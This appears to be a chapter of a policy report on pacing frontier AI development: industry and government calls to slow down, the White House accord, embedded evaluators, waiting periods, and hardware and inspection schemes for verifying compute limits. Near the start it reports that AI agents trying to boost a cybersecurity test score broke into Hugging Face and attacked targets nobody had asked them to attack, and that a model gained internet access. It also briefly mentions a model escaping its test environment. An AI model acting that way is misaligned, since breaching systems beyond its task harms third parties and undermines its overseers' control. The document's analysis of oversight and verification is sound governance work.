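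### Calls to slow down together

Employees of rival AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), including leaders such as Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta AI's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. They wrote that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world lacks the tools to slow the whole frontier. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools. Because they were asking only for the ability to slow down, they could support the request without agreeing that it was time to do so. John Schulman, chief scientist at the AI company Thinking Machines, added that developers should start designing the mechanisms themselves before the government got involved.

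That month, OpenAI agents trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Axios reported that Sam Altman called it the first security breach he had experienced "viscerally". He later said developers might have to pace AI to give society time to prepare for new levels of capability.

On 3 September, the legislators who led the drafting of frontier AI laws in New York, Illinois and California issued a press release, *Lawmakers Behind Strictest US AI Laws Urge Tech Companies to Slow Down* (Gounardes, Bores and colleagues, 2026). It called on all frontier developers to immediately establish a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework", which they would negotiate jointly and third parties could verify. As a press release, it did not oblige any developer to respond. It also called for cooperation to last until progress on safety had "demonstrably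 surpassed" the race for capability. Nobody has a common unit for the two kinds of progress, so the developers would have had to invent one before they could tell when this condition was met.

Nine days later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), the head of one of those developers gave two reasons for slowing down. First, AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. Second, in the Hugging Face breach, a swarm of agents had attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the internet with a persistent botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

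Amodei proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier developer admits embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside the company with access like an employee's.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law stands in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

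Anthropic committed itself only to the first step, which it could take without its rivals. Under this plan, developers would keep training models but take enough time to make them safe, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had done so. Amodei thought a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers. He thought that with today's models, an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

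Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk all backed the September call, according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). Their support made it common knowledge that the heads of four competing developers favoured slowing down together. That could help a good deal in an assurance game, but a developer in a prisoner's dilemma might have offered the same support. The endorsements also included no limits or dates that anyone could check.

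### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI did stop some of its own work. Altman said the July breach had forced it to pause model training, and in August it announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning. It also stopped training and testing its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after one of them gained limited access to the internet.

These pauses are modest evidence that the developers are not in a prisoner's dilemma, where a developer would never stop alone. OpenAI stopped although its rivals had not promised to join it, presumably because a model that escapes its test environment can hurt the company that built it. But the pauses were short and OpenAI was under public pressure, so they don't show that OpenAI would give up a lasting advantage.

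OpenAI also decided for itself when to resume. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes the new safeguards. Frontier training has no live internet access, and a central system can cut off a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. A model now has to pass one review before it moves from research to use by staff, and another before release. Developers that wanted to cross a threshold together could agree to complete the first review on the same day, because a model that staff can use can help build the next one.

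### The accord's four layers

OpenAI's training was still paused on 29 September, when its president, Greg Brockman, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Donald Trump. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI in general.) The other signatories were Amodei for Anthropic, Sundar Pichai for Google, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia. As Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, explains, a company that trains and deploys frontier models should establish four layers of control:

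1. Internal controls monitor what the models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release. They cover risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. The company should also make sure that its models don't hack into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes the problems they reveal.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
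4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from the teams running the controls and from both sets of auditors, and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and acknowledged that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. For now, the accord creates no legal duty. Trump called it "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves.

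The layers might catch a failure like the July breach sooner. But they don't slow anyone down, because a developer could pass every audit while training as fast as its chips allowed. They also do little to reassure rivals, because the findings go to the developer's own board. If Google's auditor found that Google had crossed a dangerous threshold, OpenAI might not hear about it.

Companies also have a mixed record on their earlier voluntary promises to the White House. They scored far better on watermarking than on protecting model weights, and they may again do best on promises that take little effort and are easy to show they have kept.

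The accord may help developers cross capability thresholds together mainly through its regular meetings, which give six competitors a place to negotiate with the president's approval. Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). *Tech giants vow to safeguard ‘super intelligence’* (The Hitavada, 2026) reports that Zuckerberg also called it a start and described it as an accord "that the whole industry could come to". But the Chinese developers of the strongest open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, were not among the six. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, treated the matter as largely settled and praised the companies for "accepting responsibility" for safety.

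### Evaluators inside the company

An embedded evaluator would have much closer access than the accord's outside auditor needs. Amodei wants evaluators to have continuing, employee-like access and to examine the training process as well as finished models. They would check whether a developer follows its safety practices and keeps its commitments, and they would report incidents. Access to internal schedules and computing records might let them tell whether a developer started a training run a month early, which an auditor can't tell from the finished model alone.

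Anthropic agreed in October to let METR assess its models and safety practices, and embedded evaluators had begun work there by the end of November. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) says the White House accord "advocated similar steps across the industry". That overstates the similarity, because a company can hire an outside auditor without embedding the auditor's staff.

With evaluators only at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind can learn whether Anthropic is keeping its word, but Anthropic learns nothing about them. The evaluators may still help, because they could raise the rivals' trust in Anthropic above the 50% that was enough in the assurance game. But Anthropic could still rush because it would be as unsure of its rivals as before.

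The effect also depends on what the evaluators may tell outsiders, since news of a developer's progress can make its rivals hurry. In November, for example, METR published its finding that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. The public has a strong interest in knowing this, but so does a competitor deciding whether waiting would leave it too far behind.

Evaluators for a joint crossing could report a breach to the other parties within a day, and give details of a developer's progress only to a regulator. Anthropic would have to accept that they could report a breach without its permission. Otherwise, a rival that heard nothing couldn't tell whether there had been no breach or Anthropic had blocked the report.

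Amodei cites banking as a precedent, since supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's employees. Karpf (2026) objects in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that those supervisors have an effect only because the government can impose serious penalties. Karpf doesn't think the AI industry can restrain itself, and notes that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's public offering. Altman, by contrast, said OpenAI would delay its own until it could "make confident safety decisions".

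The objection to the voluntary version is sound if developers are in a prisoner's dilemma, where exposing a breach is not enough without a penalty. Amodei had already asked governments to require other companies to admit evaluators, and the November essay lists this as one of five principles for a federal law. Such a law could supply the penalty.

### A wait before the next model

The other principles are risk assessments, testing and auditing, a speed limit on self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. Under the speed limit, the most concrete of these, a developer that had trained a significantly more capable frontier model would wait before using it to make future models more capable. Amodei suggests a wait of 60 to 90 days at first, and would let a qualified government agency extend it substantially. The aim is to prevent what he calls "full RSI", in which models build their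 own successors, generation after generation, without human intervention or understanding.

Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. After it trains a model that advances the frontier, it will wait that long before applying the model to research "aimed at improving the capabilities of future AI models". Anthropic could still use the model for safety research during that time. The restriction may be hard to enforce, since a tool that makes training more reliable helps with both kinds of research.

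Suppose developer A finishes a much stronger model on 1 January, and developer B finishes an equally strong one on 1 March. The table shows when each could start using its model for research under different rules.

| Rule | A starts | B starts | A's head start |
|---|---|---|---|
| No wait | 1 January | 1 March | 59 days |
| Only A waits, for 14 days | 15 January | 1 March | 45 days |
| Only A waits, for 60 days | 2 March | 1 March | None; B is a day ahead |
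| Both wait 60 days | 2 March | 30 April | 59 days |

The third row helps explain why Anthropic promised to wait 14 days while recommending at least 60 for everyone. A developer that waits alone can lose its whole lead. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) attributes the difference to pressure on developers to satisfy investors and keep pace with each other.

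If both developers wait equally long, both slow down but A keeps its head start, so the rule doesn't make them cross together. That could change if a law, like Anthropic's own promise, covered only models that advance the frontier. B's model, which only matches A's, might then be exempt. A would wait until 2 March, B could start on 1 March, and they would cross the threshold almost simultaneously without having agreed on a date. Finishing up to 60 days early would then give A no research advantage, so A would have less reason to cut corners.

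Developers could abuse the definition, though, by concealing how good a model was or by dividing a large advance into several small ones, each too minor to count as "significantly greater". The agency would also have to decide whether an unreleased model counts as part of the frontier. If it doesn't, A and B could both have to wait because neither had released anything.

Even a strict rule might delay research by less than the length of the wait, because researchers can keep using the previous model. If they work at 80% of the speed the new model would allow, they do the equivalent of 48 days' work during a 60-day wait and lose only 12 days. If the new model would have doubled their speed, they lose 30 days. In general, the delay is *w*(1 − *f*), where *w* is the length of the wait and *f* is the researchers' speed with the old model as a fraction of their speed with the new one. The rule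 therefore has the largest effect when a new model is a big improvement on the last one, which is when extra time is most valuable.

*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates the total effect using a model of AI progress from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In that model, a 60-day wait delays artificial superintelligence (ASI) by 126 days and a 14-day wait delays it by 37, so a wait about 4.3 times as long produces a delay only 3.4 times as long. These figures depend on one forecast of how quickly AI will improve itself, but the reason for them is more general, since research continues with a model that is only slightly behind. Even the 126-day delay is well short of the year or two that Amodei hoped to gain.

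The mathematician Häggström (2026) makes a cruder calculation in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. If AI escapes human control after six more generations, six waits of 14 days would postpone this by 84 days. Häggström assumes for the sake of argument that no progress occurs during the waits, so the result is more favourable to Anthropic than Gould and Bostock's 37 days. Häggström thinks a company that might destroy the world should delay doing so whatever its rivals do.

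This argument would not be decisive for a developer that believed its rivals would cause the same disaster without it. But Häggström is right that a conditional promise can become an excuse, especially if each company waits for the others to promise first.

### The lead over outsiders

Even if the leading American developers all waited, they would still have to consider developers outside the agreement. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), Sebastian Raschka calculated from benchmark scores that on 3 December the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models sold to the public, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind.

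If research at the leading companies stopped completely during each wait while the outsiders continued at full speed, a 14-day wait would use up about 15% of a three-month lead, a 60-day wait two thirds, and a 90-day wait nearly all of it. The companies would have to wait again with the next generation.

But research wouldn't stop. If a 60-day wait set the leaders back only 12 days, they could go through seven generations before losing three months. If it set them back 30 days, they would lose three months after three generations. That is probably enough to make the first few waits acceptable, though it wouldn't allow a slowdown of a year or two. To slow down for that long, the leaders would have to slow the outsiders as well. Amodei would do so partly by keeping controls on chip exports, and he hopes for some coordination with China.

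Comparisons with open-weight models may understate the leading developers' advantage. Raschka compared publicly available models, but the leading developers also have stronger unreleased ones. Anthropic recently paused the general release of new frontier models, which could shrink its public lead without changing its internal lead. Chinese developers may have unreleased models too.

The gap also varies by skill. In October, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models were six to seven months behind in cybersecurity, about twice Raschka's overall figure. Neither estimate directly measures how well a model can automate AI research, the ability that the waiting period concerns. Outsiders that learn from the leaders' published models would also slow down if the leaders published less.

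Whether a developer is an outsider also depends on legal jurisdiction rather than on whether it releases open weights. Amazon didn't sign the White House accord, but an American statute could bind it. That statute would not directly bind the developer of Kimi, which is closer to the frontier than Amazon.

### Who gains from the rules

Sacks, who had welcomed the accord, called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes regulation for its own benefit. A company that has just sold shares to the public can afford audits, resident evaluators and long waits more easily than a small competitor can. Anthropic would also help define the practices that everyone else had to copy. Since it already follows some of them, its compliance costs would rise less than its rivals' would.

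Other parts of the plan fit this accusation less well. Amodei wants a federal law mainly to set a minimum standard that states could exceed, and says that complying with it should not protect a company from lawsuits. A company seeking legal protection would more likely ask for the opposite. The waiting period would also burden the leading developer most, at least if it applied only to models that advanced the frontier. The risk of capture is greater with the evaluators and audits, because how much a newcomer had to spend would depend on the details of the law.

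Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read AI newsletter, agrees with Amodei about state laws and liability but thinks Anthropic's standards are much too low. The disagreement in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) is partly about how companies influence each other. Amodei relies on a "race to the top", in which one developer adopts a responsible practice and others copy it to attract staff and customers. Anthropic encourages new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice won them over. Amodei concedes that a race to the top works best for the leading company, and that being ahead also speeds up the whole field.

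Mowshowitz replies that a company can also set an example from second place, and that Anthropic's "top" is still "woefully inadequate". If so, Anthropic is speeding up a dangerous race in return for too little safety. Amodei answers that the company has often given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission.

Other developers could plausibly copy the use of embedded evaluators, which demands little of them and may appeal to recruits. They are less likely to copy a 60-day wait, because a developer that waits gives up some of its lead to any rival that doesn't.

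### What developers released in the meantime

Frontier development did not visibly slow down in the autumn. On 9 November, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 174 on Epoch AI's index of many benchmarks, beating the record of 169 held by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Top scores had been rising by about 14 points a year, so the five-point gain equaled about four months of progress. Eight days later, Epoch AI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied the new record.

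On 18 November Google DeepMind released Gemini 4 Neon, its fourth model in seven weeks, according to the testing company Artificial Analysis. Pichai had signed the accord about seven weeks earlier. None of these releases broke a promise, since the accord set no speed limit and Anthropic had promised only to admit evaluators. Developers had also probably started work on many of the models before September, so the releases are weak evidence of whether the companies had begun to slow their internal development.

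If the leading companies are only about a week apart, Anthropic could lose its place by waiting even 14 days. Epoch AI's index can't settle this because it compares models after release, and companies may finish training in a different order.

METR's finding of a near-doubling of speed is more worrying than the release dates, because it comes close to one of Anthropic's tests for the automated research threshold. The two measures may use different baselines, but Anthropic, which has promised more about pacing than any other developer, seems to be close to the threshold where pacing is most important.

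Anthropic's clearest sacrifice so far is delaying the start of pre-training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. According to The Straits Times, Amodei said no safety incident had prompted the delay, and that the company had used the time to move staff to security and monitoring and to fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January, but it will make that judgement itself, and no rival is required to wait too.

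## Checking a limit inside a rival's data centres

An embedded evaluator could confirm to OpenAI that Anthropic was still delaying its next training run, and both companies work under the same laws. Chinese and American developers would have less reason to believe evaluators from each other's countries.

Suppose the United States and China agree that nobody will train or run AI research systems above a set level of ability until both countries are ready to cross it together. Inspectors can't measure research ability by examining a chip, so negotiators would have to define the level in terms that inspectors can check. They could cap the computing power used in any training run and list the models that each side may run on a large scale, including for a company's internal use.

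Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe how one side, the verifier, could check such rules in data centres that the other side operates. They consider only work that occupies thousands of advanced chips for several months. The operator first declares, in confidence, which chips it owns and what it used them for. The verifier then has to establish four facts:

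- The operator really did the work it declared.
- The declared work obeys the rules.
- The known data centres did no other large-scale work.
- The operator has no other large collection of AI chips.

A cheat will exploit whichever of these the verifier checks worst. If the verifier would catch 90% of breaches on three of them and 20% on the fourth, its chance of catching a careful cheat is about 20%.

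### Six layers of checks

Baker and colleagues group the possible methods into six layers. In principle, each layer could establish all four facts by itself, so using several would provide backup.

| Layer | What it observes | What it can miss | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Code, data and models on the chip | Flaws or hidden functions in the chip | Weak versions on sale; secure ones need major work |
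| Network taps | Data passing between chips or servers | Work on links without a tap | Ordinary taps on sale; versions for rival states unproven |
| Power meters and other sensors, with recomputation | How hard the chips work, and whether declared results are genuine | Work small enough to fit in the margin of error | Some parts exist; the analysis is unsolved |
| Whistleblowers | What employees know and choose to report | A breach by a small, loyal group | Could start soon |
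| Interviews | Contradictions between employees' accounts | Convincing lies | Could start soon |
| National intelligence | Communications, computer systems and human sources | Whatever the rival hides well | Agencies already do this |

Security features inside the chips would give the clearest view. Secure boot makes a chip start only with approved system software. That software could sign a certificate recording the code, data and model used in each job. But the verifier would rely on its rival's chips, which might come from a manufacturer in the rival's country. Intel reported that researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in its own and AMD's comparable security technology in 2024. Engineers usually can't repair hardware flaws after manufacture, and Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing four million Nvidia H100 chips would cost $120 billion.

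Network taps are separate devices that copy or record the data on a cable, so the verifier can add them to existing data centres. Taps would work best between individual chips, but the links there carry terabytes every second over proprietary hardware that engineers would have to redesign. Taps between servers are easier to install but capture less data. Even there, a link carrying 100 gigabytes a second would fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds, so a tap has to record a sample or a summary.

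Power meters could help the verifier account for every chip's time, but chips vary widely in how much of their theoretical speed they use. Suppose a data centre runs 10,000 chips for 30 days, or 7.2 million chip-hours. The operator declares a training run that would use all of those chip-hours at 40% of the chips' theoretical speed. If its engineers have secretly reached 50%, the run takes only 5.76 million chip-hours, which leaves a fifth of the total for something else. The verifier could assume 50% from the start, but then an honest operator that manages only 40% would seem to have a fifth of its chip-hours unexplained.

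The remaining layers depend on people. OpenAI named 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google DeepMind named 1,254 for Gemini. If 287 people knew of a breach and each had an independent 1% chance of reporting it, there would be a 94% chance of at least one report. Baker and colleagues suggest that operators regularly send employees to the verifier's office, so that a visit doesn't identify anyone as an informer. But if AI did most of the work and only 20 people knew of a breach, the chance of a report would fall to 18%. Automated research, which the parties want to limit, would therefore weaken this layer as they approached the threshold.

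Intelligence agencies can gather evidence without the operator's cooperation, but that evidence is harder to show to others. An accusation made without showing evidence may not resolve the dispute, as the United States found when it accused Russia over its 9M729 missile.

### Inspectors as a substitute for technology

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, argue that physical access can often replace this technology, so governments wouldn't have to wait for all of it. For instance, engineers could design chips that prove their location by how quickly they answer signals from servers around the world. Inspectors could instead visit the data centres, count the chips and install cameras to check that none leave. They could start immediately if the operator let them in.

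Counting chips doesn't show how they are being used. Nuclear inspectors can measure how far a country has enriched its uranium, but computations leave no physical traces, as Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse point out in *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* (2025).

Inspectors could still make some computations impractical. Scher and Thiergart favour dividing chips into groups of, say, 128, with fast links inside each group and very slow links between groups. The slow links could carry the text that a model reads and writes, but not the much larger updates that chips exchange during a big training run. Inspectors would need to see the cabling, but they wouldn't need access to the code.

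That would enforce only half of the agreement. A finished model could still do research inside such a group, because it could exchange text with people and other models over the slow links. The verifier would need another way to check which models were running.

Scher and Thiergart think governments could probably verify many agreements at very short notice, but say the vast majority of the methods they describe first need years of research. Both claims can be true only if governments accept very intrusive checks at first.

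### Recomputing part of a training run

A developer could lie about the size or data of a training run it declares. Repeating the whole run would cost as much as the original, so researchers have looked for ways to repeat small parts of it. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes that chips occasionally save a copy of the model's weights and that developers keep enough information to show inspectors how training produced each copy.

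*SciCheck* (2026) describes a procedure for scientists to check each other's models, which shows how a developer could check a limit inside a rival's data centres. Suppose a training run has 100,000 steps. In each step, the model processes a batch of data and the training software adjusts the weights.

1. The developer divides the run into 1,000 segments of 100 steps. For each segment it records the starting weights, the state of the training algorithm, the batches of data and the final weights.
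2. It hashes the records, then hashes the results in pairs, and continues until a single hash remains. It publishes that hash, after which it can't alter any record without the change showing.
3. The verifier chooses segments with a random number that didn't exist when the developer published the hash, such as one from the next block of a blockchain.
4. The developer hands over the chosen records, each with about ten other hashes that link it to the published one.
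5. The verifier loads the starting weights, repeats the 100 steps with the same data and compares the result with the recorded final weights.

Let *w*₀ and *w*₁ be the recorded weights at the start and end of a segment, and *w*′ the weights that the verifier gets. The comparison is

‖*w*′ − *w*₁‖ / ‖*w*₁ − *w*₀‖

which is the distance between the two results divided by the distance the weights moved during the segment. An honest record gives a ratio near zero. A ratio near one means that the verifier's result missed the recorded one by as much as the whole segment had changed the model.

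The ratio is rarely exactly zero, because different chips round numbers differently and the discrepancies build up. *OVIG* (2026) therefore treats results as honest if the difference stays within a set boundary. If the boundary is too tight, the verifier accuses honest developers, and if it is too loose, a cheat can alter the record without being caught.

The verifier doesn't need to check many segments. If a fraction *p* of them is false and the verifier checks *n* at random from a large number, the chance of finding at least one false segment is

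1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If 1% of the work is false, a verifier that makes 300 checks has a 95% chance of noticing. It needs 3,000 checks for the same chance if only 0.1% is false. The number of checks needed doesn't grow with the size of the data centre, which keeps the cost down. But in a fleet of a million chips, 1% is 10,000 chips, easily enough for the kind of project that Baker and colleagues want to catch.

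Random checks are also poor at finding a single false segment. If a developer presented parts of two different runs as one, only the segment where they join might be false, and checking 50 segments out of 1,000 would find it 5% of the time. Baker and colleagues recommend also testing every segment in ways that take little compute, such as looking for sudden jumps in the weights.

A record that reproduces the right result may still be a fake made afterwards. To make faking harder, the verifier can require the developer to start from random weights and take the data in a random order. It can also check that the model has memorised its most recent data most strongly, as a real model would at that point in training. These defences have had only limited testing. The random order is also incompatible with much reinforcement learning, where the model generates new data during training.

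Recomputation can only test what the operator declared, so the verifier must also add up the computing power that the genuine runs used and compare the total with what the chips could have done in that time. This is why Baker and colleagues put recomputation and power meters in the same layer.

### When neither side trusts the other's chips

The verifier needs a computer on which to repeat the work. The operator won't load its weights onto a machine that might copy them, and the verifier won't trust a machine that its rival built. Researchers in nuclear arms control spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* reports that they failed with anything more complex than extremely simple chips.

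Cankaya's working draft avoids the need for a shared chip. It relies on a kind of network tap that Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, designed to send out only hashes. A check would go as follows:

1. The verifier's taps hash everything that enters or leaves a group of servers.
2. An optical splitter gives both sides the same copy of those hashes. The operator recalculates them to make sure that the taps are sending nothing else. The simplest splitter is just strands of glass fused together, so either side can examine it under a microscope.
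3. The operator keeps the underlying data in its own building.
4. Later, the verifier picks some of the hashes at random. The operator feeds the matching data into a sealed room containing at least three small computer systems, one that it trusts, one that the verifier trusts and one that a third party trusts.
5. Each system repeats the computation and checks it against the rules. If all of them agree, a very short verdict leaves the room. If they disagree, nothing leaves and the parties investigate.

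Repeating AI work at a reasonable speed requires powerful chips that perhaps nobody fully trusts. Cankaya proposes that a small trusted computer send such a chip the inputs but withhold the operator's claimed result, so that a rigged chip can't simply return the expected answer.

The draft assumes that a cheater wants to stay hidden. Unlike an open attacker, who can try again after each failure, a secret cheater loses as soon as one attempt is discovered, so the verifier can deter cheating with imperfect checks.

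False alarms could undermine this. If the verifier made 300 checks a week and one honest computation in 1,000 failed because of a technical fault, it would get about 16 false alarms a year, and a cheat could blame a real discrepancy on the same kind of fault. Cankaya wants the parties to agree beforehand on a series of increasingly intrusive investigations that ends with a finding of either error or malice, but leaves the details open.

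The taps are also easier to use on finished models than on training runs. A few hundred chips can run a model by themselves, so the text going in and out crosses a small number of cables. For a training run, the verifier would have to surround the whole cluster with taps or tap the much faster links inside it. The slow links that Scher and Thiergart propose could complement the taps by obstructing large training runs while the taps check which models are running.

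Even then, the verifier would do best to check only whether each model is on the approved list, because that is a matter of fact. If the agreement allowed a powerful model to write software but not to do AI research, someone would have to judge the purpose of the software it wrote.

### Chips that enforce the rules

All these checks detect a breach only after it has begun. A flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG, would stop the forbidden computation from running. Ammann, who helped to develop the proposal, and Hastings-Woodhouse describe a secure processor next to each AI chip that monitors the instructions and data going in and out. It could block the chip from joining a training run above the agreed size, or from continuing a run until the model had passed its tests. The processor and the chip would sit in an enclosure that disables them if anyone tampers with it.

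The parties could change the rules by sending the processors an update that takes effect only if enough parties have signed it. For a joint crossing, the update could raise the limit on every chip on the same day. No party would have to trust a rival to wait, because starting early would require breaking into thousands of enclosures without triggering their tamper protection.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes an alternative that builds the controls into the AI chip. Around 10,000 small security blocks would each keep a usage allowance that shrinks as the chip works, and the chip would stop when its allowance ran out. Each block would need fewer than 40,000 transistors, so together they would take up about half a percent of an H100. If each licence lasted a week, the parties could stop a cheating developer's chips within a week by refusing to renew it. But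 an allowance only counts operations, so to enforce a limit on individual training runs, the system would also have to identify which chips were working together.

No single enclosure protects all 10,000 blocks, because they are spread across the chip. A FlexHEG is easier to protect, but it relies entirely on one processor, and nobody has published how much it would slow down the AI chip.

A system that can stop forbidden work can also stop legitimate work. Whoever gained control of the updates could shut down a rival's AI industry, and a flaw in the design could let an outsider do the same. Requiring several parties to approve each update reduces this danger but lets a few of them block a change, as with shared keys. A state might reasonably accept inspectors who can only report a breach but refuse hardware that can switch off its data centres.

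### What exists in late 2026

Researchers have built many of the parts but no complete system. Cankaya has reproduced the exact arithmetic of a small language model, Qwen3 4B, in a simulation that doesn't need the original type of chip. The software is still slow, and it covers running a model but not training one. Britain's AI Security Institute has tried out confidential safety tests with Anthropic and the privacy group OpenMined. Those tests used the kind of security features that Baker and colleagues expect a determined state to defeat.

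Stock exchanges and telephone companies already use network taps. Engineers still need to test the version with mutually distrustful processors, and friendly experts need to try to break it. Engineers at Amodo Design have begun experiments on wiping a machine's memory in a way an outsider can confirm, which would help show that a server isn't hiding a model.

Zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a computation was correct without revealing the data, could eventually replace the sealed room. Cankaya cites a system that took 803 seconds on one chip to prove a single pass of a 13-billion-parameter model over 2,048 tokens. At that speed, one chip could complete 300 checks in almost three days, which is feasible, but today's leading models are far larger.

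Ansari rated 20 hardware methods in April 2026 and found that those a treaty would need most are the least mature. Software can already distinguish AI training from other work with 95% accuracy in cooperative data centres, but nobody has systematically tested it against operators who disguise their work. Chips that reliably count their own operations, including FlexHEGs, have no working prototype. Ansari cites an estimate that they would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to deploy widely. If work had begun in April 2026, they would be widespread between late 2031 and 2034.

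In 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could design and test one version of a FlexHEG in under two years and then add it to existing chips. Two years later, Ansari's more cautious rating looks more accurate.

Researchers are now focusing on equipment that engineers can add to existing data centres. In *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*, Cankaya reports that they have mostly agreed on a first version, with monitoring devices outside the chips and a separate cluster for checking declared work. Cankaya's draft sets a goal of installing such a system within weeks or months, for less than 10% of the cost of the hardware it monitors. Nobody has yet shown that this is possible.

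### How fast the verifier has to be

The verifier also has to discover a breach in time. Let *D* be the detection lag, *R* the time that the parties need to confirm the breach and respond, and *T* the time that a cheat needs to gain a decisive lead. The agreement protects those who keep it only if

*D* + *R* < *T*

Nuclear inspectors similarly estimate a country's "breakout time", how long it would need to produce enough material for one weapon, and schedule visits accordingly. Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse warn that nobody can predict improvements in AI nearly as well.

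The top score on Epoch AI's index has recently risen by about 14 points a year. Suppose a developer breaks the limit and keeps up that pace while the others make no progress, and that a seven-point lead would be decisive. It would gain that lead in about six months. If inspectors take a month to find the breach and another to confirm it, and the other parties take a month to respond, they will finish about three months before then.

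| Cheat's progress | Time to gain 7 points | Lead after 3 months | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 points a year | 6 months | 3.5 points | 3 months to spare |
| 28 points a year | 3 months | 7 points | No time to spare |
| 70 points a year | 5 weeks | 17.5 points | About 8 weeks too late |

The middle row is close to the near-doubling of speed that METR found at Anthropic, and the last row matches the fivefold speed-up in OpenAI's definition of its Critical level. A cheating developer may also accelerate as its models improve. If it starts at 14 points a year and its speed doubles every month, it gains seven points in about 2.4 months. A verifier that assumed constant speed would plan for six months and be too slow.

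The seven points are only an assumption. A much smaller lead might be decisive if it included the ability to automate research. The index also covers only released models, and a developer that was cheating would keep its best model hidden.

The parties can increase *T* by setting their limit further below the dangerous level, though they would give up some useful capability. A cheat that had to gain 14 points instead of seven would need six months even at 28 points a year. The parties can also shorten *R* by agreeing in advance on what happens after a confirmed breach. Governments that argue for years, as they did over the missile, would fail this condition at any of the speeds in the table.

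Rule-enforcing chips would shorten *D* and *R* the most, but they are the furthest from ready. Inspectors and network taps could keep up with progress at the earlier rate, but they would have difficulty keeping up if the parties waited to introduce them until AI was already doing most of its own research.

### Hidden chips, better methods and stolen models

Checks inside a known data centre can't detect chips elsewhere, a problem Cankaya and colleagues don't try to solve with their taps. Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips from the factory instead of searching for secret buildings, because developers are getting better at spreading one training run over many sites. Only a few factories make the most advanced chips, so inspectors could track new chips fairly easily, but they would have more trouble finding chips that companies have already bought.

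Better training methods would weaken any scheme that counts chips. Epoch AI's best guess is that these methods improve tenfold each year. At that rate, a forbidden system that needs 100,000 chips today would need 10,000 in a year and 1,000 in two, which is about the smallest project that Baker and colleagues hope to detect. They accept that no agreement based on counting chips can hold back a particular capability forever. Verification would give governments time to understand new capabilities and prepare defences before those capabilities spread.

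Checks on training would not reveal the theft of a finished model, because the thief does no training, and running the model takes far fewer chips than training it. The agreement would therefore have to include strong protection for model weights, and the verifier would have to check which models were running as well as how developers had trained them.

### What inspection gives away

To check declared work thoroughly, the verifier needs the model weights, training data and code, which are a developer's most valuable secrets. Information about which chips a company owns is less sensitive. The United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapons bases were, and revealing the location of a data centre is hardly more dangerous.

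The sealed room would keep the main secrets in, but every verdict reveals a little information. Even a deliberate fault could pass one bit to the verifier, so Cankaya would have the parties agree on how many faults to tolerate. At 1,000 bits a day, stealing a model with a trillion eight-bit parameters would take about 22 million years. But ten bits could reveal a test score and 256 could reveal an encryption key, so Cankaya allows practically no leakage to the verifier. As with any disclosure between rivals, the verifier should report only whether the operator kept to the limit.

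The parties also have to decide how much certainty they need. Fairly poor monitoring was enough in the two-developer game, and better inspection mainly reduces the penalty required. For example, raising the chance of detection from 60% to 90% would cut the deposit calculated earlier from $200 billion to $125 billion. That reduction could justify letting inspectors count chips and install power meters, but it is a weaker reason to give a rival's equipment access to the weights, particularly before anyone has tested the sealed room against a real attack.

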